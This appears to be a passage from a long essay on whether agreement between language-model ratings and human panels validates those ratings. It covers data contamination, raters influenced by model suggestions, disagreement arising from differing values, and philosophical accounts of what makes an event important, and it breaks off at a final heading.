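Training on human answers does not always raise agreement. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained on survey participants' earlier answers. On new questions, its correlation with the average human answer was 0.59, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary version.

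### Training labels from people like the panel

Even when all the test items are new, a model may have been trained on judgments from the same kind of people who rated them. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) had GPT models rate 687 metaphors, such as "lawyers are sharks", on qualities like familiarity. All the human ratings came from university students, as most ratings of this kind do. Mangiaterra and colleagues warn that a model can match such datasets by matching the group that dominates them, and cite earlier findings that models agree less well with children and people from outside Europe.

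When a model is trained and tested on ratings from the same kind of people, a high correlation shows that it can predict how those people rate. Holding out random events for the test doesn't change this, because the same people supply the ratings for both training and testing. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) examined the problem in tests of language understanding. On one dataset, a model could usually identify which of the most productive contributors had written an example. When the researchers kept particular contributors' examples out of training, the model failed to generalise to those examples. Because those contributors wrote examples instead of rating them, and models have improved greatly since 2019, the result points to a risk for importance ratings but is weak evidence of how large it is.

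The remedy is to keep some raters, as well as some events, out of the training data and use them for testing. If the panel in the vividness example consisted of television producers, a second panel of accountants might care less about vividness, and the model would agree with them less. That drop would be worth investigating, although it could also mean that accountants value different things. Changing the panel won't expose the bias if everyone is drawn to vivid events.

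### Raters who have seen the model's answers

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how seeing a model's suggestions affects raters. Crowd workers labelled 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about vaccines and the pandemic, using a list of 20 themes. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without suggestions, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

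The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 when judged against people who had worked alone and 0.79 when judged against people who had read GPT-4's suggestions. Suggestions from Llama, an open model, produced a similar rise, from 0.44 to 0.79. The suggestions also changed what the labels implied about the community. People working alone found four quotes in which someone based vaccine decisions on data, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

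The suggestions may have helped, since people checking 20 themes can easily overlook one. If so, the assisted labels would be better, and 0.79 would be closer to GPT-4's real accuracy. The experiment had no outside standard to settle this. Either way, 0.79 partly measures how readily people accept suggestions. The same worry applies to the proverbs study, where the assistants saw the model's explanations while rating.

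If a model's ratings influence human raters even slightly, the model can look good when it is worthless. Suppose five raters' independent importance ratings correlate with one another at 0.30 and are unrelated to the model's. Each rater then sees the model's rating and moves three-tenths of the way towards it. If the model's ratings and the raters' original ratings are equally spread out, the results are as follows.

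| Correlation | Raters working alone | Raters influenced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Between two raters | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Between the model and one rater | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Between the model and the panel mean | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Correlation ceiling for the panel mean | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The model now agrees with each rater almost as well as the raters agree with each other. The panel also looks more reliable than before, because the calculation counts the model's influence as part of the raters' shared signal. High agreement among raters therefore doesn't show that their judgments are reliable if they have all seen the same suggestions.

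Testing a model against a second model instead of a human panel doesn't make the test independent. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama's labels had an F1 score of 0.62 against GPT-4's, compared with 0.44 against those of people working alone. Two models trained on much of the same text may agree because of that shared text.

### Checks for contamination

Researchers can test a model on events that happened after its training data ended. The model can't have memorised ratings of those events if the cut-off date is right, but Conde and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify that date for commercial models. Using new events also doesn't remove a learned bias, as in the tornado example. New events are also harder to rate, because a model has information about what followed a bank failure in 2008 but may have none about a failure last week. A lower correlation on new events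 therefore isn't proof that the model had memorised the old ratings.

Unpublished ratings avoid that difficulty, because the events themselves can be old. Ratings for 364 of the metaphors that Mangiaterra and colleagues used were not online before the models' training cut-off. Where separate figures are available, GPT-4o's correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.60 to 0.79 on the unposted sets and from 0.37 to 0.71 on the posted ones. The comparison is crude because the sets differ in language and in which property of the metaphors people rated, but memorisation should have produced higher correlations on the posted sets.

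Models have had mixed success predicting the results of unpublished experiments. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that GPT-4's predictions of treatment effects correlated at 0.85 with the real effects in one large collection, and about as strongly in a set of unpublished studies. *Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions* (2024) reports that a specially trained GPT-3.5 predicted the direction of 79% of effects in its main dataset but only 55% in 12 unpublished experiments, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 50%. With only 12 experiments, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 29% to 78%, so the drop may be much smaller or larger than it looks.

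A model can't recall ratings that were never published, but it may still have learned from similar labels or similar people. The metaphor ratings, for example, came from students, and the model may have learned from other students' judgments even if these ratings were never posted.

Unusual tasks can test whether a model's answer changes when a familiar item changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words to alter their meaning. In one scenario, a person "always pays off their debts first before buying things for themselves"; in the altered version, the person puts debts before food for their children. The average human rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, but GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81.

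That looks like a stock response to a familiar sentence. But one item is little evidence, and a small model may have given too much weight to the words about debt. To test judgments of importance, researchers could change a parent's emergency hospital admission to a routine eye test. Passing would show that the model responds to the change, but it could still share the panel's tendency to favor vivid events.

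Researchers can probe a model directly for memorised material. A common method, described in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025), is to hide part of a test item and ask the model to guess it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that mark essays, instead gave each model the first 150 words of essays from two public collections and compared its continuations with the originals. None of the 22 combinations of model and collection showed unusual overlap, but the paper says this doesn't rule out contamination.

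A better way to test whether a model has memorised a dataset's ratings would be to name the dataset and ask for the mean rating of, say, item 37, without describing the item. Asking the model to continue an essay doesn't test this, because it could remember the essay without its mark. A model that gave many of the ratings correctly would almost certainly have memorised them, but one that failed might still have learned from the ratings without being able to recite them.

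Searching for the test data also has gaps. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compared web searches with probes for signs of memorisation on a popular exam-style benchmark. In science and technology subjects, the probes flagged about 38 percentage points more of the material than the searches did. Yet *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) cites evidence that methods that don't search the training data are ineffective at detecting contamination. Both findings can hold if a clear positive result from a probe is evidence of contamination but a negative result is only weak evidence against it. Searching the training data directly is possible only if a model's developers publish it, and even then a search can miss reworded copies.

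### Learning what matters from other people

A defender of the models can reply that people also learn what matters from others. Children learn from adults that funerals matter, and junior editors learn from senior ones which stories to lead with. If learning from other people disqualified a judge, it would disqualify the human raters too.

The reply is right about learning. When a medical student's judgments match her teachers', we conclude that she has learned medicine, and we don't discount the match because they taught her. But we can conclude this only because we have separate evidence that her teachers know medicine, such as patients who recovered. Her agreement with them gives us a reason to trust her but no new reason to trust them. Likewise, a model trained on a panel's ratings can deserve as much trust as the panel does, at least for events like those it learned from.

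The reply fails if it is meant to show that the model's agreement is further evidence about importance. If the raters all learned from the same newspapers, the judgments of ten raters are weaker evidence than ten independent judgments would be, but this doesn't make the model's agreement with them any stronger as evidence.

People can also correct some of what others taught them about importance by seeing the consequences. Someone who ignores a letter from the tax office, for example, soon finds out that it mattered. A model may learn about such consequences from written accounts. It would then be like a second witness to a robbery who had talked to the first but had also seen part of it. The model's correlation with the panel can't show how much of its judgment came from learning about consequences and how much from other people's ratings.

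Training a model on raters' judgments is fine if the only aim is to predict those raters. If a newspaper wants to sort thousands of tips the way its editors would, it should train a model on their past choices. Learning even the editors' shared taste for vivid stories would improve the model's predictions. The newspaper would still have to test the model on tips outside the training set, using editors who hadn't seen the model's suggestions. But it couldn't use the model to check its editors' judgment, because both the model and the editors would rank the film star's burning car level with the change to bank reserves.

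## When raters disagree because they care about different things

A newspaper that trains a model on its editors' choices has to decide what to do when the editors disagree. Some disagreement will come from carelessness, as when an editor skims a tip at the end of a shift. Some will come from unclear instructions, if one editor takes "important" to mean important to readers and another to the country. The rest would remain even if every editor read every tip carefully and understood the question the same way, because people value and need different things; a factory closure, for example, matters more to someone whose brother works there.

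Several papers divide the causes further. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which concerns abusive comments online, adds problems in the text and true randomness. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) draws on interviews and earlier research to distinguish cases where the instructions leave the answer open from cases where the item does. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) has an example of each. When a sentence begins "Berlin decided", one rater may label Berlin as a place and another as an organisation, and a line in the instructions would settle which label to use. But whether a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and no instruction can supply that information. Rating the importance of a memory such as "the biopsy results came back" poses the same problem, since raters who don't know the results have to guess.

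Different values could easily be the largest cause of disagreement about importance. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, Sandri and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement about offensive language into sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the main cause. Judging importance seems to leave at least as much room for personal standards as judging offensiveness.

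### What the correction for noise leaves out

Researchers who correct a correlation for noise, as Cumlin does, count any difference between a rater and the average as error. The table describes three invented panels of five raters. In every panel, any two raters correlate at 0.30, but the reason differs from panel to panel.

| Why the raters differ | If the same people rate again | If the instructions improve | Ceiling for the panel mean |
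|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Their answers change | They still differ | 0.83 |
| Unclear instructions | Their answers stay the same | They agree more | 0.83 |
| Different concerns | Their answers stay the same | They still differ | 0.83 |

The ceiling is the same for all three because each person rated each event only once, and a single rating can't show which part of it would stay the same if the person rated the event again. Researchers could find out by asking some raters again a month later and by trying clearer instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* attributes much of the disagreement between models and people to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions, because models and people disagree mostly on texts that people also disagree about among themselves. But people who care about different things would also disagree about some texts and not others,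 so that pattern alone doesn't identify the cause.

But clearer instructions can hide a difference in values. *Data Annotation as Measurement* recommends improving the instructions both when they are ambiguous and when answers depend on raters' values. Editors told to rate events by the number of jobs lost will agree more, but only because whoever wrote the instructions has decided whose concerns count.

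*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) describes its human ratings as "highly subjective and diverse", then treats the variation between raters as noise when it estimates the correlation ceiling. That is a reasonable way to estimate how well a model could predict the average, but what the result means depends on why the raters differ. If they were careless, the average of a large panel is close to what each of them would have answered with more care, and a corrected correlation of 0.90 shows that the model nearly matches their considered opinion. If they cared about different things, it shows that the model nearly matches an average that may not be any rater's opinion.

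Noise may account for only a small share of disagreement. Ahn and colleagues analysed a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. They subtracted each question's average answer from each person's answer and found that 61.2% of the remaining variance was stable across the two occasions.

If that share held for the panels above, deviations from the average would make up 0.70 of the variance in a person's ratings, of which 0.43 would be stable and only 0.27 noise. A model that gives everyone the same rating for an event still can't exceed 0.55 with one person, but a model that knew each person's stable views could reach √0.73, or 0.85. (These were survey questions, and importance ratings may be more or less stable. Some stable differences also come from people who misread an instruction in the same way both times, or who simply like high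 numbers.)

### A factory closure

Suppose ten people rate the importance of a factory's closure from 1 to 5. Five live in the town and rate it 5. The other five are investors with no stake in the factory, and they rate it 1. A model that answers 3 matches the panel mean but is two points away from every rater's answer.

| Model's answer | Distance from the panel mean | People it matches | Mean absolute error per person | Mean squared error per person |
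|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 of 10 | 2 | 8 |

Comparing the model with individuals instead of the mean doesn't settle which answer is best. Answering 1 or 5 gives the most exact matches, answering 3 gives the lowest squared error, and all three give the same absolute error. The replacement test of Calderon and colleagues also favours 3. If we set aside one of the townspeople who answered 5, the remaining ratings are four 5s and five 1s. The root-mean-square distance from those ratings is 2.98 for the person's 5 and 2 for the model's 3. The result is the same for each of the ten, so the model beats every member of the panel on this event.

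Whether 3 is a good answer depends on how the rating is used. If it sets the length of a news story, a medium-length story is a compromise. If a program sends an alert only for events rated 4 or more, the townspeople get no alert about the closure.

The two groups can rank several events in opposite orders, and the panel mean then depends on how many of each group the researchers recruited. The last three columns of the table show the mean for panels of ten with six, five and four townspeople.

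| Event | Townspeople | Investors | Six of ten | Five of ten | Four of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The factory closes | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| A bus route ends | 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| The central bank cuts interest rates | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Two software firms merge | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

A model that reproduces the townspeople's ratings has a correlation of 1.00 with the panel that has six townspeople and −1.00 with the panel that has four. Replacing two of the ten raters therefore changes the same model's correlation from the highest possible value to the lowest. With five of each, every event has the same mean, so the correlation can't be calculated.

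Real groups rarely disagree this completely. If the two groups' ratings are instead uncorrelated and equally spread out, and everyone within a group gives the same ratings, the model's correlation with the panel mean is p/√(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the share of townspeople on the panel. The correlation is 0.97 when townspeople make up 80% of the panel, 0.71 at 50% and 0.24 at 20%. A paper that reports the number of raters but not who they were therefore omits information that could change how we interpret the correlation by this much.

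Correcting for noise doesn't help here. In a panel with five people from each of these unrelated groups, 20 of the 45 pairs agree perfectly and the other 25 have a correlation of zero, for an average of 0.44. The usual formula then gives a ceiling of 0.94. The model that follows the townspeople agrees perfectly with half the panel and has zero correlation with the other half. Its correlation with the panel mean is 0.71, which corrects to 0.75, so a researcher would conclude that it was decent but could improve. A model that averaged the two groups would have a correlation of 1.00 with the panel mean, above the ceiling, but only 0.71 with each person.

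### Letting raters mark every defensible answer

Asking for a single rating can also make people who agree appear to disagree. Two editors may both think a 3 or a 4 is reasonable, then choose different numbers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in the tests researchers use to choose a model to replace human raters. In the paper, "rating indeterminacy" means that the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so a rater may consider more than one rating correct. Under forced choice, the rater has to pick one. The alternative is to ask for a response set, in which the rater marks every reasonable answer.

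Response sets would show whether 3 is a sensible rating for the factory closure. Perhaps the investors would accept anything from 1 to 3, and the townspeople anything from 3 to 5. All ten would then accept a 3. If each rater would accept only their own number, none of them would accept it. The forced-choice ratings are the same in both cases.

Researchers also have to combine the answers, and Guerdan and colleagues compare several ways of doing so. Suppose ten editors decide whether an event is important enough to report. Three would accept only "yes", two would accept only "no", and five would accept either. When those five have to choose, four say no and one says yes.

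| How researchers combine the answers | Result |
|---|---|
| The most common forced choice | No |
| The share of forced choices for each answer | Yes 40%, no 60% |
| One set of acceptable answers for the event | Yes and no |
| The share of people who accept each answer | Yes 80%, no 70% |

Suppose one model chooses "no" and marks only "no" when asked for every reasonable answer, while a second chooses "yes" but marks both. The first scores better under standard validation because its choice matches the majority's. The second does better if we instead compare each model's marks with the share of editors who accept each answer. Its squared errors add up to 0.13 (0.2² plus 0.3²), compared with 0.73 (0.8² plus 0.3²) for the first. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison.

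Researchers can't work out the response sets from forced choices alone. If 30% of people say yes to an event and 70% say no, the share who would accept "yes" could be 30%. But if three in ten of those who said no would also accept "yes", the share is 51% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30). A program that reports every event most people would accept as important should then report this one. Guerdan and colleagues show that infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion can fit the same forced choices. They also prove that the two methods will always rank models in the same order only under a strong condition that seldom holds.

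Their experiments cover 11 rating tasks, on qualities such as relevance, fluency and toxicity, and nine commercial models. For each measure of agreement, they select the model that agrees best with people, then test how well it does a job such as filtering out bad texts or estimating how common they are. The model selected by standard validation, which uses forced-choice agreement, did as much as 31% worse than the one selected with response sets, though the gap was usually smaller. The first version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, put the largest gap at 34%, based on one collection of online comments and five models.

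The human response sets in these experiments were simulated. In a revision that used eight models, Guerdan and colleagues started from people's real forced choices and assumed that a certain share of those who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this share over the range they found in the models, which had answered every question in both formats. For the fluency of summaries, the share ranged from 0.10 in one model to 0.53 in another. Models clearly differ in how they choose between answers they rate as reasonable, but how people choose is still unknown. This matters because the best forced-choice measure selected nearly as good a model as response sets did when the assumed share for people was below about 0.2 to 0.3.

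That measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions and gives a different result depending on which one is the standard. It worked best with the human distribution as the standard, which heavily penalizes a model for almost ruling out an answer that people gave. With the model's distribution as the standard, it did badly on fluency, picking GPT-3.5 Turbo although Claude 3.5 Sonnet best estimated how many texts were fluent. That choice added 28 percentage points to the estimate's error, even assuming that people would accept only the answer they had chosen.

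The remedies require fairly little extra rating. With both kinds of rating for only 100 items, Guerdan and colleagues could select models almost as well as with complete response sets. They also suggest offering raters a clearly defined "maybe" option. Their method covers only scales with separate options, so it doesn't apply directly to continuous ratings from 0 to 100. Marking every acceptable answer also takes raters more effort, and a ten-point importance scale has 1,023 possible response sets. Raters could instead give just the lowest and highest ratings they would defend, which leaves 55 possible ranges.

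Response sets can't resolve a difference in values, though. If half the panel accepts only a 1 for the factory closure and the other half accepts only a 5, the response sets show the split but give no reason for a model to follow either half.

### Averages, individuals and the spread of opinion

Current evidence suggests that models predict average ratings much better than they predict one person's ratings or the range of ratings people give. The most detailed evidence comes from Ahn and colleagues, who tested language models' predictions for individual participants in four public datasets. The models usually had a description of each person, such as age, politics and earlier survey answers. In one dataset of 133 questions, the models' average answers correlated at 0.77 with people's average answers. But after Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each question, the predictions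 explained only 4.4% of the remaining variation. Across the four datasets, this figure ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%.

They call such models item-mean surrogates, because much of their accuracy comes from predicting the average answer. Predicting that each person would give the average of other people's answers was more accurate than the model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The comparison is unfair to the model, since averaging needs the human answers that the model is supposed to replace, but it shows that a method can score high on accuracy without any information about the person.

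Noise explains only part of the failure. In the survey that people took twice, most of the stable variation was specific to the question. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do and coriander less. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of this part, and the model recovered about 10%. Describing the people in more detail helped only a little. In the dataset with 133 questions, the model explained 0.10% of the variation with no description, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with a full record of earlier surveys. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1. The latest models might do better, but the study gives little evidence that a stronger model is enough.

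The model did best on questions about support for government policies, where it recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variation, compared with 0.4 on the other questions. The descriptions may contain more information relevant to policy, or the model may use that information better. A chatbot with information about its user's job, health and family might therefore judge what matters to that user better than these figures indicate.

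Models also tend to give a narrower range of answers than people do. In three of the four datasets, the typical standard deviation of the predictions for a question was between 49% and 63% of that of the human answers, and in the fourth it was 99%.

Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, found a similar pattern in ratings of words and pictures. On one set of pictures, GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.81 for arousal (how stirring a picture is) and 0.89 for valence (how pleasant it is). But in every comparison, the models' ratings of each item varied less than people's, even though the instructions asked for the full range of the scale. The smaller variation isn't surprising, since each model's "participants" were 20 separate runs, but anyone who used those runs in place of a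 human panel would underestimate how much people differ.

None of this is a fault if the average is the target, but it becomes a problem when someone treats agreement with an average as evidence about individuals. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used such predictions and found that 35 had checked only the averages. A model could reach a correlation of 0.80 with a panel's mean importance ratings by predicting what people generally find important, yet be poor at predicting what matters to the person it is talking to. A chatbot needs to predict what matters to that person when it decides which memories to keep.

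### Alternatives to the panel mean

Researchers can ask a model to match the whole distribution of ratings. For the factory closure, it would answer 1 half the time and 5 half the time, so its answers would show the split in the panel. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares human and model judgments this way and proposes methods for bringing the two distributions closer. It also cites Ni and colleagues, who found that models are generally poor at predicting human disagreement.

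Even a perfect match would be of limited use to any one person, because a townsperson who asked about the closure would get a 1 half the time. Ahn and colleagues point out that shuffling a model's predictions among people leaves the distribution unchanged but gives most people someone else's answer. In one of their datasets, training on people's earlier answers widened the spread of the model's predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the question-specific variation it recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7. If a panel rates carelessly, a model that matches its distribution also reproduces the effects of that carelessness.

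Reporting results by group avoids some of this. A table that gave the model's correlation as 1.00 with townspeople and −1.00 with investors would be much more informative than any single figure. But someone has to choose the groups, and the obvious ones may not be the most relevant. Car ownership, for example, could be a better guide than age or sex to who cares about a bus route. Dividing a panel also makes each average less reliable. If raters correlate with each other at 0.30, averaging two of them instead of ten lowers the reliability of the mean from 0.81 to 0.46. Splitting ten raters into five groups of two would replace one fairly good average with five poor ones, unless people within a group agreed much more closely than people in general.

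Another option is to name the person or purpose in the question. "How important is this closure to someone who works at the factory?" has a much narrower range of sensible answers than "How important is this closure?", and an investor can try to answer it too. Coll and colleagues did something like this when they asked 73 people to rate memories from one person's point of view. But other people may guess wrongly, and models seem to be bad at predicting individuals. The person's own ratings are better evidence where they exist, but nobody can have rated events that haven't happened yet. Naming a purpose can also leave raters disagreeing about the purpose itself, as when editors agree to rate stories by their value to the front page but disagree about what the front page is for.

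The case for averaging is strongest when a group has to make one decision together. A newspaper, for example, can't print a different front page for every reader. The mean gives each rater's number the same weight and minimizes the total squared distance from everyone's ratings. Ahn and colleagues accept that a study that needs only a population average can use a model that predicts averages well, without any information about individuals.

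Even then, the panel has to represent the people the decision affects. If a fifth of the newspaper's readers live in the town, their ratings should have a weight of 0.2 and other readers' ratings a weight of 0.8. The closure then scores 1.8, whatever mix of people the researchers recruited. This weighting requires separate results for each group, so researchers still need to know who the raters were when they average ratings for a shared decision.

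Averaging each event separately can also be unfair when the decision covers several events. With six townspeople and four investors on the panel, the factory closure and the bus route have the two highest means, so a newspaper with room for two stories would run both of the townspeople's favourites and nothing the investors care about. It could instead run each group's first choice, the closure for the townspeople and the software merger for the investors. Ranking by panel mean would not put those two stories at the top as long as one group outnumbers the other.

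## Whether importance has a true value that raters could miss

In a hypothetical panel from 1866, a hundred naturalists rate that year's scientific papers from 1 to 10 and agree on every rating. The ratings have no noise, so the correlation ceiling is 1, and the panel doesn't split into groups with different concerns. Everyone gives a 1 to Gregor Mendel's paper on inheritance in peas. Few scientists took any notice of Mendel's paper until 1900, and biologists now treat it as the beginning of genetics.

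The panel seems to have made a mistake. Whether it did depends on what it means to call an event important, and there are at least four accounts of that:

- The aims account: the event matters to a given person's aims.
- The group account: a group regards the event as mattering.
- The ideal-judge account: informed and impartial people would judge that the event matters.
- The value account: the event makes a large difference to what has value, whatever anyone thinks of it.

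A prompt like *AURA*'s, which just asks for an event's importance, leaves raters to choose an account of importance, and two raters can choose differently without noticing. David Hume described a similar problem with words of praise in *Of the Standard of Taste*. People who share a language all applaud elegance in writing and condemn affectation, but when critics discuss particular works, they turn out to mean different things by those words. Raters may likewise all agree that important events deserve attention but disagree about what makes an event important.

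### What matters to a person's aims

On the aims account, a rating is wrong if it misstates how far an event helps or hinders what a person wants. A unanimous panel can make this mistake even when its members rate events only for themselves. Suppose a factory starts leaking poison into a village's well, which slightly changes the taste of the water. Every villager might rate the new taste 1 out of 10, although they all want to stay alive and the water is killing them.

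Agreement with a panel usually shows little about what is important to someone whose aims differ from the raters'. But some events affect almost any aim. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, divides an event's impact into value impact, which matters to agents with particular goals, and objective impact, which matters to agents in general. He imagines robots on another planet that care only about collecting pebbles. If all their pebbles turned into worthless obsidian, the robots would lose everything they value, but people on Earth would have no reason to mind. An asteroid that hit the robots' planet would be bad for anyone on it, human or robot, because being destroyed would prevent them from pursuing any goal. Many events have both kinds of impact. Someone who gets a promotion may care about the new job itself, but the extra money would be useful for almost any purpose.

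If people with very different aims all give an event a high rating, a likely explanation is that it has objective impact. A model that agrees with them is then probably right about a new person in the same situation. A unanimous low rating suggests only that the event doesn't affect most people's aims. It could still be a disaster for someone with an unusual aim, as the obsidian is for the robots.

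"Objective" has a limited meaning here. The asteroid matters to agents on the planet it hits, whatever they want, but it may not matter to agents elsewhere. Turner also accepts that an agent that valued every outcome equally would be an exception.

### What a group regards as mattering

On the group account, a rating of Mendel's paper describes the attitude of some group, such as the naturalists of 1866. A single rater can be wrong about that attitude, and so can a small or unrepresentative panel. But if the panel includes the whole group and everyone answers sincerely, its unanimous rating can't be wrong, because the rating describes only the group's attitude. On this account, the naturalists were right to give the paper a 1, and biologists today would be right to give it a 10, because they are a different group.

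On this account, therefore, agreement with a panel is very close to validity. Researchers would still have to show that the panel represents the group, that its average is reliable and that its members gave their real opinions, but they wouldn't need evidence about the events themselves.

The account has trouble explaining how people can disagree with their own group. Suppose one naturalist had said, "None of us thinks this paper matters, but it does." If "important" means what naturalists regard as important, she would have contradicted herself. Yet people often say such things about neglected problems, and others understand them and are sometimes persuaded. The account fits better when the group's opinion is itself of interest, as when a newspaper wants to know which stories its readers regard as important.

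### What informed and impartial people would judge

Hume's essay is about beauty, but it raises the same problem. He begins with the view that "All sentiment is right". A thousand people can feel differently about the same poem and all be right, on this view, because a feeling doesn't refer to anything beyond itself, whereas only one of a thousand opinions about a matter of fact can be true. Hume replies that nobody applies this consistently. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem as absurd as someone who claimed a molehill was as high as Tenerife. The idea that all tastes are equal is plausible only when the things compared are nearly equal.

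Hume's solution is to give some judges more authority than others. Good judges have strong sense and delicate perception, have practised on and compared many works of the kind in question, and are free from prejudice. He takes their joint verdict as the standard of taste.

Hume illustrates delicate perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Each kinsman had noticed only one of the two tastes. If researchers had averaged the scores of everyone who tried the wine, both observations would have almost disappeared, and a model that matched the average perfectly would have missed them. Hume adds that the kinsmen's palates would have been just as good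 if nobody had emptied the cask, but the others would have been harder to convince.

Most raters can overlook a fact that they would accept as relevant to importance once they saw it, such as a line in a company's accounts showing that it can't pay its pensions.

On the ideal-judge account, a rating is wrong if informed and impartial people would reject it. Even a unanimous panel can be wrong if its members all lack the same information or share a bias. How much agreement with a panel shows therefore depends on how informed and impartial its members are. Hume argues that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, even if people dispute the answer. Researchers could, for instance, test how much the raters know about the events and ask whether they have a stake in them. They can't define good judges as those who give the right ratings, because that would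 be circular.

Philosophers disagree about how ideal the judges have to be. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-ethical fact, and Firth admitted that any plausible description of it would be "a partial description of God". In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe objects that it is unclear how we could find out what this observer would think, or why its judgments should bind us.

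Ben-Moshe prefers a more modest standard, adapted from Adam Smith. People learn to see themselves as others see them. They then realise that real onlookers are often ill-informed or have something to gain, so they imagine a spectator without those faults. At first this spectator may still share the assumptions of its society. In a slave-owning society, it might weigh the interests of "everyone concerned" but count only slaveholders. A universal spectator counts everyone the act affects. By this standard, a hundred slaveholders who knew the facts and had no personal stake might all wrongly agree that a slave auction was a minor event.

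Even good judges may disagree. Hume says that a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and that no standard can settle such differences. Two informed and impartial people might similarly disagree about whether saving a dying language is more important than curing a rare skin disease. On the ideal-judge account, such events have a range of correct ratings.

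The ideal observer account allows raters to contradict each other in a way that the aims account doesn't. If one person rates an event 9 for her own aims and another rates it 2 for his, both can be right, but at most one can be if the ratings are claims about what any ideal observer would think. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory partly because it allows this kind of genuine disagreement.

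It also matters whether the ideal judges' verdict makes an event important or is only good evidence that it is. The philosopher Kawall explains that, in ideal observer theories of ethics, acts are right because the observer would favour them. If importance works the same way, ideal judges can't all be wrong about it. If their verdict is only evidence, they can all be wrong, and something else must make events important.

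### What makes a difference to value

In *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, Kahane proposes that an event's importance depends on how much difference it makes to the total intrinsic value in some domain, compared with other things in that domain. Intrinsic value is the value, good or bad, that something has in itself and not because of what it leads to. The domain can be a person's career, a country or the whole universe. The greater the difference an event makes, the more attention it deserves.

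An event's importance can therefore differ from its intrinsic value. A slip of the tongue is hardly bad in itself, and a headache is worse. But if the slip offends a client and ruins someone's career, it is far more important for that career than the headache, though still not important for the country. Similarly, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassination is historically important mostly because of the upheaval that followed, not because of how bad his death was in itself.

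An event's importance can also change because of other events. Kahane argues that the playwright Ben Jonson would have been more important in English culture if Shakespeare had died young, even if Jonson's own work and influence had been the same. *On Keeping Things in Proportion (2019)* explores a similar view, on which a thing's importance depends on its share of the world's total value. A bridge collapse might be the most important event of a quiet month but a minor one if a war starts a week later. A system that rates each memory only once, as Generative Agents did, can't account for such changes.

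In Kahane's view, large effects are neither necessary nor sufficient for importance. A machine that moved lifeless planets in distant galaxies without making anything better or worse would have enormous effects, but they wouldn't matter. Kahane also argues that if Max Brod had destroyed Kafka's manuscripts, as Kafka asked him to, they would still have been important works of literature, even though nobody would have read them or been influenced by them. It is hard to see how they could have been important on the group account, since no group would have had an opinion about them.

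The value account also differs from Turner's objective impact. If people were being tortured on a distant planet, Kahane's view would imply that this was important because of how much suffering it involved. But it would have no objective impact on the robots, since they care only about pebbles and are in no danger.

Raters can be more badly wrong on this account than on any other, because an entire society could overlook something that makes a huge difference to value. Agreement with a panel supports a rating only if there is independent reason to think the panel notices such differences. The account also assumes that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them, which many people reject. Value can still depend on people's minds under this assumption. A headache is bad because someone feels it, but a panel's ranking doesn't change how bad it is.

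Kahane recognises that people also use "important" in a merely descriptive way. A sharp eye may be important for counting blades of grass, but that gives nobody a reason to care about it unless they already want to count grass. Much of what counts as important on the aims account may be important only in this sense. That makes the value account a poor guide for some software. A gardening assistant whose user wants to count grass should remember the details that help, even if the project has no value.

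### Danto on significance and the future

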